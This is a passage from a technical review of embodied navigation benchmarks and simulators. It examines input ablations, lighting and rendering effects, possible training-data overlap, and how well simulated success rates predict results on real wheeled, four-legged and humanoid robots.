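Privileged information is less of a problem when only the training uses it. The program that steered UnrealZoo's tracker during recording had access to the target's true position, but the policy did not. Such a test is fair as long as the policy doesn't receive the extra information during the test.

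Privileged inputs can also make a failure easier to explain. UnrealZoo's navigation agent was always given its target's location but reached it in only 32% of episodes on the rooftop. Its failures must therefore have come from trouble with the route, the obstacles or the timing of its jumps, rather than from failing to locate the target. Replacing one estimated input at a time with a perfect one is an easy way to find out which part of a system needs work.

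### Taking vision or language away

An agent can also succeed without using the inputs it supposedly depends on. If most routes in a benchmark lead through the nearest door and end about 10 m away, an agent can learn that pattern and ignore the instructions. Researchers can detect such shortcuts by training a version without images or without instructions, because any success it still has can't be due to the missing input.

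When Krantz and colleagues moved Room-to-Room into Habitat in 2020, they tested a simple baseline agent with each of its inputs removed in turn. The full agent reached the goal in 20% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings. Versions without instructions or without colour images each reached it in 17%, so most of the agent's success didn't require it to follow instructions or recognise anything by colour. Without depth, it did no better than an agent that moved at random.

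Wang and colleagues included a random agent in VLN-PE. It moved only 0.11 m on average, apparently because it soon chose the stop action by chance, yet it succeeded in 3.0% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings. Some goals must therefore be close enough to the start to count as reached. The Habitat-trained policy that succeeded in 4.7% of episodes on the four-legged robot did barely better than this random agent.

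UnrealZoo's navigation task needs a similar baseline. A simple program could ignore the mask, turn towards the target's known position, walk, and jump whenever it got stuck. If it succeeded in 40% of episodes in the factory, the trained agent's 52% would be much less impressive. On EVT-Bench's distracted task, the equivalent baseline would ignore the written description and follow the nearest person.

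### Dimming the lights

Wang and colleagues tested three policies in VLN-PE under different lighting. NaVid, the large model, uses only colour images. CMA, the small model from the earlier body and controller tests, uses colour and depth. So does RDP, a policy that Wang and colleagues built to predict a short path instead of a single action. The success rates for the humanoid in unfamiliar buildings, in per cent, are:

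| Policy | Bright light | Dim light | Light on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid (colour only) | 22.4 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| CMA (colour and depth) | 18.8 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| RDP (colour and depth) | 22.0 | 22.3 | 22.8 |

NaVid loses more than half of its successes in dim light, a drop much larger than the roughly 3 points that chance could explain over 1,347 routes. Adding a light to the robot barely helps, perhaps because it causes reflections on the wall ahead and leaves the sides dark. NaVid and RDP look equally good in bright light, so a team that tested only there would not discover NaVid's weakness in dim light.

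Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, which doesn't change with the lighting in the simulator. That is plausible, but the policies differ in other ways. CMA and RDP trained in VLN-PE, while NaVid came from Habitat without further training. RDP also receives its position relative to the starting point, which would help it keep track of its route in the dark.

Wang and colleagues could separate the effect of depth from that of training by using their Habitat-trained version of CMA, which also takes depth as input. If that version's performance also stayed stable in dim light, the evidence that depth is responsible would be much stronger.

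A stable score can also mean that a policy makes little use of colour. Krantz and colleagues' results suggest this may be true of CMA, which came from the same project as their baseline agent. Replacing every colour image with a black one would test this. If CMA still succeeded in 17% of episodes, it would be relying on depth and instructions alone, and better lighting or textures could do little to improve it.

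### NaVid in the splatted laboratory

NaVid did even worse in the laboratory that Wang and colleagues rebuilt with Gaussian splatting. The table compares its success rates, in per cent, with those of two policies trained on VLN-PE's scanned buildings but not in the other two settings. CMA-CLIP is CMA with a different language encoder.

| Policy | Scanned buildings | Synthetic homes | Splatted laboratory |
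|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 22.4 | 18.6 | 5.8 |
| RDP | 22.0 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| CMA-CLIP | Not reported | 15.3 | 16.7 |

In the laboratory, NaVid mostly turned on the spot and travelled only 1.4 m on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that rendering noise was the cause. Splatting can blur the floor and distant objects in ways that people may not notice but that could cause errors in a model with no depth input.

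The other policies' results show that the routes can be completed, but they may overstate how well those policies navigate. RDP travelled 18.4 m on average and came near the goal in 54% of episodes, so it may have passed some goals by wandering around the single laboratory. After training on 160 laboratory episodes, it travelled about half as far and succeeded slightly more often, in 30.6% of episodes.

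NaVid also seems to have run fewer episodes than the 640 in the laboratory test set. Its success rate of 5.81% does not match any whole number of successes out of 640, but it does match 15 out of 258. Running fewer episodes cannot explain so large a gap between the policies, but they may not have been tested on the same routes.

The laboratory itself might explain NaVid's poor result there. It contains a crane, a robot statue and workbenches, which are rare in the houses where researchers usually train these models. The images could also be darker or have less contrast, and NaVid is clearly sensitive to that. The humanoid robot and the style of the instructions probably aren't the cause, because NaVid reached 18.6% in the synthetic homes with the same robot and similarly generated instructions.

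A small piece of evidence suggests that splatting doesn't always break such models. Sun and colleagues ran Uni-NaVid, a related model, on a wheeled robot in a real room and in a splatted copy of it, and found that the model behaved similarly in both. But they give no success rates, and theirs was a different splat, which may have had fewer defects.

Researchers could test the guess properly by taking one of the scanned buildings where NaVid succeeds about 22% of the time, rendering thousands of images of it and fitting a splat to them. They would keep the original collision surface, routes, instructions and robot, and match the brightness of the images. If NaVid's success fell to around 6%, rendering noise would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 22%, something about the laboratory would be the more likely cause.

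A quicker check would use real photographs of the laboratory that were left out when fitting the splat. Researchers could render the splat from the same viewpoints and compare the actions NaVid chooses for each photograph and its rendered image. This wouldn't measure success over a whole route, but it would show whether the rendering makes NaVid turn when it would otherwise walk forward.

### Scanned and synthetic scenes

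Sun and colleagues report that all the models they tested on OmniNavBench failed more often in Matterport3D scans than in synthetic scenes, on every robot. They blame irregular shapes, clutter and narrow passages in the scans.

The claim is too strong for the data. The failure rate is defined as 100% minus the success rate, and four of the 12 combinations of model and robot had no successes, so their failure rate must be 100% in both kinds of scene. The overall success rates imply only 19 successes in about 1,200 runs, nine of them from OmniNav on the four-legged robot. Most of the other combinations had one or two, so a single lucky run could determine which kind of scene looked harder.

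The results in VLN-PE are also mixed. NaVid did better in scans than in synthetic homes, but RDP did worse. Whether scans are harder probably depends on the model and the particular routes.

Even a reliable difference could have several causes. Scans look different, with blurred textures and lighting fixed at the time of scanning, and they have different layouts and more clutter. The tasks may also differ, because OmniNavBench's synthetic scenes include offices and shops, while its scans may have longer routes or fewer people to follow.

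Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

- To test image style, they could put clean synthetic textures on a scanned building without changing its shape.
- To test clutter, they could remove the loose furniture and keep the original textures.
- To test the task mix, they could compare routes with the same robot, length and types of step in both kinds of scene.

Testing a program that has an exact map and always knows its position would also help identify the cause, because it doesn't use images. If it fell or got stuck more often in the scans, the layout would be at least partly responsible. If it did equally well in both kinds of scene, the images or the tasks would be more likely causes.

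### Test scenes in the training data

Scenes that a benchmark holds out may still appear in other data used to train a model. OmniNavBench keeps its 58 test scenes separate from its own training scenes, but Sun and colleagues tested models that other groups had already trained.

OmniNavBench uses 85 Matterport3D scans. If each scan is a different building, at least 56 of them are also Room-to-Room training buildings, because Matterport3D has only 29 others. Sun and colleagues don't report how many of these are test scenes, so a model trained on Room-to-Room could already have seen some of OmniNavBench's "unseen" buildings. Judging by the scores, any such exposure didn't help much.

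VLN-PE keeps Room-to-Room's original split between training buildings and others, which allows a rough check for memorisation. In bright light, NaVid succeeds in 21.6% of episodes in the training buildings and 22.4% in the others, so familiarity seems to bring no advantage. But in dim light it scores 14.6% and 10.0% respectively, and with the light on the robot, 18.4% and 11.2%. NaVid may benefit from remembering a building when the image is poor, or the unfamiliar buildings may be harder in bad light. For CMA and RDP, scores in the two sets of buildings differ by at most 2.5 points under all three lighting conditions.

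The risk that a model saw UnrealZoo's test maps in training depends on the type of model. Zhong and colleagues trained their small tracker on recordings from known scenes, so its own network can't have learned the test maps. But a segmentation model or GPT-4o might have trained on images of them, since the scenes are commercial products that sellers advertise with screenshots and other customers can use in games. OpenAI hasn't published a list of GPT-4o's training images, and Zhong and colleagues don't report checking for overlap.

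A model gains much less from seeing a few screenshots of a castle than from practising in it. The screenshots might help it recognise a gate, but they wouldn't teach it to follow someone through the courtyard. Recordings of people playing a game on the same map would be more of a concern, because they could show where the corridors lead.

One easy test for a memorised layout is to flip every camera image from left to right and swap the agent's left and right actions. This mirrors each scene without access to the editable files, so it would work even with UnrealZoo's compiled scenes. For written routes, researchers would also swap "left" and "right" in the instructions. Signs would be reversed, so scenes with important text would be unsuitable. If a model did much worse in the mirrored scenes, it might have been relying on a remembered layout. To rule out the flipping itself as the cause,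 researchers would need to run the same comparison in newly built scenes that no model could have seen.

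## Whether simulator scores predict results on real robots

A team that tests in simulation usually wants to know two things about the real world. One is how often a policy will succeed on a real robot. The other is whether the policy that does best in simulation will also do best in reality. A simulator can be bad at the first and good at the second, as these invented success rates show, in per cent:

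| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 40 |

Simulator X scores every policy 30 points too high but ranks them correctly, so a team using it would choose C, the best policy. Simulator Y's scores are right on average and never off by more than 20 points, but they would lead the team to choose A, the worst policy. Simulator X is therefore better for choosing a policy, though a hospital that expected the 90% it predicts would get only 60%.

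Researchers often measure agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, as for simulator X, and −1 when they lie on a falling one, as for simulator Y. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real scores, and that it doesn't directly measure whether the ranking is right. The paper therefore also uses mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest gap in real score between that policy and any policy the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages those gaps across policies. Simulator X scores 0. For simulator Y the gaps are 20, 10 and 20 points, so it scores about 17.

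### The agents that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) is the founding study of this question for visual navigation. It introduced the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, Pearson's correlation between simulated and real scores with one data point per policy. The researchers scanned a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room in three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into Habitat. They then tested nine point-goal policies on a small wheeled robot, the LoCoBot, and in the scanned copies, using the same starting points and goals. Each policy ran 45 times in each setting. The real runs took 40.5 hours in total, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

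The first tests used the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that walked into a wall at an angle slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from the old position to the new one, so the policies had learned to slide around corners and get credit for a path through the wall.

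Turning sliding off made the simulated scores much more informative:

| | Challenge settings | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average simulated SPL (real average 0.57) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

In Kadian and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the three policies trained with sliding had an average SPL of 0.61, against 0.55 for the six trained without it. These results are milder than their statement that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" on a real robot, though the comparison isn't clean because the six also trained with simulated movement errors. Sliding clearly inflated the simulated scores. Under the challenge settings, simulated SPL was 0.16 too high for the three policies trained with sliding and 0.08 too high for the others.

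The improved correlations are probably a little too high. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise on nine policies and reported the highest correlation for those same policies. A fairer check would choose the settings with some policies and measure the correlation with others. Nine policies is also a small sample. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.97 for the 0.88 correlation. Still, the effect of sliding has an obvious physical explanation, so removing sliding is unlikely to have helped by luck alone.

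Simulator scores predicted real results best with the noise set to zero, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their noise model, based on earlier measurements of the LoCoBot, didn't match conditions in the room. Adding detail to a simulator can evidently make it less predictive if the detail is wrong. Deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned 3D model also lowered the correlation between simulated and real scores by 23%.

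### Later studies, mostly of robot arms

Much of the later work on how well simulation predicts reality concerns robot arms and hands. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) calculated the same coefficient for four arm and hand tasks. With an existing benchmark, CortexBench, it was −0.475, so policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. The coefficient rose to 0.895 with simulations that copied the real set-up more closely.

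Recently published correlations between simulator scores and real-robot results are mostly high. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) covers both navigation and object handling, but its published correlations are only for picking up, opening and closing objects. For picking up, the correlation with results from 752 real tasks was 0.96. *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds the real workspace in simulation, had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks and ranked the policies correctly on both. However, that test had only three policies, and a random ordering of three is correct one time in six.

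The direction of the error differs between simulators, so no standard correction can be applied to simulated scores. In *DREAM*, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low, while in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly too high. The second paper also includes versions of its policies saved partway through training. This gives more data points, but it probably makes ranking easier than choosing between two good finished policies, since a half-trained policy is often much worse than a finished one.

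Results from robot arms do not automatically carry over to navigation. An arm on a table sees roughly the same scene throughout, but a mobile robot that turns slightly too far sees something different at every later step.

### Training without physics

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) changed the simulator used for training, rather than the one used for testing as Kadian and colleagues had. They trained some point-goal policies with kinematic movement and others with simulated forces and a walking controller. Both kinds received depth images and output speeds. They then ran the policies on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in a 325 m² office lobby that was absent from training.

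Each row below covers 15 real runs, in which three separately trained policies each followed five routes. The simulated runs used the same routes in a scan of the lobby.

| Training | Simulated success | Real success | Average commands per real run | Times within 20 cm of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, with physics | 60% | 40% | 108 | 41 |
| iGibson, with physics | 20% | 67% | 77 | 13 |
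| Habitat, without physics | 93% | 100% | 26 | 3 |

(iGibson is another indoor simulator. The paper prints 67.7% for its real success rate, but 10 successes in 15 runs would be 66.7%.)

The policies trained without physics were clearly the best on the real robot. They also scored highest in simulation, but the other two groups ranked in the opposite order there. That reversal may be due to chance, since those two groups' real results differ by only four runs.

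Truong and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that simulation runs much faster without physics. In a comparison on a smaller robot, the policy trained without physics got about 500 million steps of practice in three days, while the one trained with physics got about 50 million in seven days. The second is that policies can learn the quirks of one physics simulation. One policy succeeded in 49.8% of episodes with Habitat's physics but only 22.3% with iGibson's, although both simulators use the same underlying physics engine.

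The real-robot test can't separate these explanations, because the policies differed both in physics and in amount of training experience. The test also depended on Spot's own controller, which is good at keeping the robot upright. The researchers couldn't reproduce that controller in simulation, so the policies with physics had been trained with a different one.

This makes the finding easier to reconcile with VLN-PE, where a simulated humanoid did better after training with the controller used in the test. In both cases, practising with one kind of movement and then using another hurt performance. If a team has an accurate model of its robot's controller, training with it seems sensible, especially for a humanoid that falls easily. If the controller already works well but the team can't access its internals, training with simple movement is probably better. Truong and colleagues also found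 an easy compromise. They measured how Spot's actual speed differed from its commanded speed and added similar errors to the simple simulation. Success was already 100%, but SPL on the real robot rose from 83 to 88 or 89 out of 100.

Speed is a weaker reason to leave out physics than it was in 2022. Yang and colleagues gave X-NavDP its additional training with full physics in only 12 hours. Their results show that full physics no longer rules out large-scale training, but not that it helped, because they didn't train a version without it.

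Even where simple movement is better for training, the test still needs physics if the robot might fall.

### Twenty paired episodes with a humanoid

Pham and colleagues checked HumanoidVLN against reality by comparing individual episodes instead of policies. They used a Unitree G1 humanoid to record a pantry and a studio room, rebuilt both with Gaussian splatting, and ran the DualVLN model on ten routes in each room, once in simulation and once in the real room.

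Navigation error is the distance from the goal at the end of an episode. Its correlation between simulation and reality was 0.935, with a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 0.97 if the 20 episodes are independent. The simulated and real errors for an episode differed by 0.68 m on average, but the simulated error was larger about as often as it was smaller, so the average error was nearly the same in both. The routes were also similar, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 means identical paths.

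This is encouraging, because the walking humanoid, the splatted room and the large model could each have caused big differences, yet the robot mostly ended up in similar places. But a high correlation between episodes is easier to achieve than it looks. A robot that never moved would have a correlation of 1, because it would end each episode exactly as far from the goal as it started, both in simulation and in reality. Some of the 0.935 may likewise come from long routes having large errors in both. The success rates for the 20 pairs would help, because a difference of 0.68 m can turn a success into a failure when the robot stops near the 3 m limit.

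The pilot has only one model, so it can't show whether HumanoidVLN ranks models correctly. JanusVLN leads in simulation, but it might do worse than DualVLN on a real G1.

The experiment also provides no direct evidence about the other robots. For example, the simulated H1 falls far more often than the simulated G1. If the real H1 had a better walking controller, its simulated scores could be far too low even though the G1's are accurate. The G1 recorded the rooms from its own camera height, so the splats might be less accurate from other heights. Pham and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and say that it doesn't establish how well the results generalise to other scenes.

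### UnrealZoo's two checks

Zhong and colleagues ran two tests outside UnrealZoo, both with the trackers trained in one scene and those trained in eight. The first, the ThreeDWorld test, shows that the trackers don't depend on Unreal Engine. But because ThreeDWorld is also a simulator, the test can't show how they cope with a real camera or motors.

The second check used a real wheeled robot. According to *Supplement Material for UnrealZoo*, a person walked an S-shaped path through an open area with distractors, and each tracker made five attempts to follow. All ten attempts succeeded. Since success couldn't separate the trackers, Zhong and colleagues reported two other measures:

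| Tracker | Average deviation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in one scene | 764 | 328 |
| Trained in eight scenes | 833 | 393 |

The supplement defines average deviation as the distance in pixels between the centre of the target's box and the centre of the image. A smaller number is therefore better, so the eight-scene tracker would be slightly worse on this measure. The numbers are also oddly large. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, an average offset of 764 pixels would put the person most of the way to the edge, which is hard to reconcile with ten successful runs.

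Overlap is supposed to be the area shared by the target's current box and its starting box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so it can't be more than 1. If the printed figures are thousandths, the values would be 0.328 and 0.393, and the eight-scene tracker would be better at keeping the person at the original position and size in the image. But that is a guess, and it doesn't make sense of the pixel distances. The table therefore can't support the supplement's claim that varied training helped on the real robot.

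The ten successes show that trackers trained entirely in simulation, in a human body, can steer a real wheeled robot well enough to follow someone past other people. One of the two trackers had trained only in an abstract room. How reliably they can do this is unclear, because the 95% interval for five successes in five attempts goes down to 57%. The simulated tests suggest that the eight-scene tracker is better, but the real trials can't confirm this because both trackers succeeded every time. A narrower corridor or a faster walker might have revealed a difference.

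### Real trials on several robots

X-NavDP has one of the broadest real tests here. Yang and colleagues ran it and three other navigation methods on a wheeled TurtleBot, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a G1 humanoid, with ten trials for each method and robot in a laboratory, a hall and an office. The table compares overall simulated success on unseen scenes with real success averaged over the three places, in per cent:

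| Method | Simulation, all robots | Real, wheeled | Real, four-legged | Real, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPlanner | 34 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| ViPlanner | 44 | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| NavDP | 61 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| X-NavDP | 84 | 63 | 70 | 60 |

X-NavDP scored highest by a wide margin in simulation and on every real robot, so the simulated scores were a good basis for choosing it. They were a poor guide to how often it works on real robots, where its average success rate was 64%, 20 points lower than in simulation. Yang and colleagues describe the real places as hard cases, which probably explains part of the drop.

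The other three methods are harder to judge. NavDP beats ViPlanner by 17 points in simulation, but on each of the three real robots it had one fewer success in 30 trials, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the three methods succeeded in the laboratory or the office, so those two sites don't help to rank them.

The correlation across all four methods is 0.89, close to what Kadian and colleagues reached after fixing their simulator. It falls to 0.49 without X-NavDP, which is far ahead of the other three. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that simulator scores can separate policies of similar quality.

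The trials also can't show whether simulation predicts which robot will do best. X-NavDP succeeded in 19 of 30 trials on the wheeled robot, 21 of 30 on the four-legged robot and 18 of 30 on the humanoid, and these results are too close to rank the robots reliably. The wheeled robot in simulation was also a different model from the real one, the Clearpath Dingo.

He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, report similar comparisons for S2E on two real robots. Their simulated test uses splatted street scenes. The real one uses 25 other situations, some empty and some with obstacles, with five repeats of each. Success rates, in per cent, are:

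| Method | Simulation, empty | Simulation, obstacles | Real, wheeled | Real, four-legged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 15 | 11 | 25 | 26 |
| CityWalker | 66 | 43 | 28 | 31 |
| S2E | 82 | 57 | 51 | 55 |

The order is the same in every column, which is a good sign, but the gaps between the models vary widely. CityWalker leads NoMaD by 51 points in the empty simulated scenes but by only 3 to 5 on the real robots. Someone who saw only the simulated scores would expect a delivery robot to work much better after switching from NoMaD to CityWalker, but would probably notice little change. The simulated and real places weren't copies of each other, so the difference in gaps could come from the simulator or from the choice of places.

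Other recent papers also test on several real robots without pairing the real and simulated runs. *SysNav* (2026), an object-search system, was tested in 190 real episodes on wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots and in 8,195 simulated ones, but the simulated episodes used public collections of scanned buildings. *QuadVerse* (2026) does match its simulator to a real scene. Its policy succeeded in 92% of 200 simulated episodes and 84% of 25 real trials, a gap that chance could explain. These results are good evidence that the policy works, but they cover only one four-legged robot and don't include a comparison of rival methods.

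### Synthetic and real training data

Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, asked whether simulation can replace real recordings altogether. Their policy, FAINT, follows a route by steering towards a series of photographs taken along it. They trained versions of it on real recordings or in Habitat and tested each one 63 times on a real wheeled robot indoors:

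| Training data | Samples | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.2 million | 44% |
| Simulation | 1.2 million | 22% |
| Simulation | 12 million | 75% |

Each real sample improved the policy more than a simulated one did. But simulated data cost almost nothing to produce, and training on ten times as much of it gave a far better policy than training on the real recordings. The training methods also differed. The policy trained on real data could only copy its recordings, while the policies trained in simulation also practised with a planner correcting their mistakes, as Image2Nav did. Suomela and colleagues think this practice mattered more than the number of samples.

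Their next experiment supports that view and gives one of the clearest reasons for caution about simulated scores. They trained five policies on 12 million simulated samples each, then tested them on 2,500 simulated routes and in 30 real runs. The policies differed in their image encoders, the networks that turn camera images into features, and in whether they had practised recovering from mistakes. ViNT is an older navigation model.

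| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| FAINT, with practice | 91% | 80% |
| FAINT, second encoder, with practice | 91% | 60% |
| ViNT, with practice | 87% | 40% |
| FAINT, copying only | 87% | 23% |
| FAINT, basic encoder, with practice | 79% | 13% |

The simulator is predictive by the usual measures, with a correlation of 0.85 and no pair in the wrong order, although there are two ties. But the simulated scores all lie within 12 points of each other, while the real ones spread over 67. In the simulator, the version of FAINT that only copied scores 4 points below the version that also practised in simulation. On the robot, it scores 57 points below. A team that saw only the simulated scores could easily have dismissed the 4-point gap and skipped the extra training.

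This is probably because the simulated agent moves exactly as commanded, so a policy that only copies perfect routes rarely strays from them. A real robot drifts into positions those routes don't cover. Pushing the simulated agent slightly off course during the test might expose this weakness, if the pushes resemble the robot's real errors. The success rules also differ, since a collision ends a real run in failure but not necessarily a simulated one.

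Suomela and colleagues also ran the simulated wheeled robot's policy, unchanged, on a drone. The drone flew at a fixed height of about 1.5 m, and the policy controlled only its forward speed and turning, so it steered much like a wheeled robot. It reached the goal on one of two easy routes. This shows that the policy can work on a very different machine, but two flights are too few to estimate a useful success rate.

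### What a test across bodies would take

Nobody appears to have published paired simulated and real navigation runs for several policies on several robots. Such a study would be substantial but possible. Testing four policies on three robots, with 20 runs of each policy on each robot, would take 240 real runs, or 24 hours at the six minutes per run that Kadian and colleagues needed. Twenty runs are enough to detect a difference of about 30 percentage points between two policies that succeed about half the time. Detecting a difference of 14 points would take about 100 runs of each policy on each robot, or 120 hours for the whole study.

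Yang and colleagues have already done much of the hard work by running 360 real trials to compare four methods on three robots. If they scanned the laboratory, the hall and the office and repeated the trials in simulation with the same starts and goals, they could see whether the simulated results predict X-NavDP's success on each robot. They would also need some easier routes, so that the other three methods succeeded often enough to rank.
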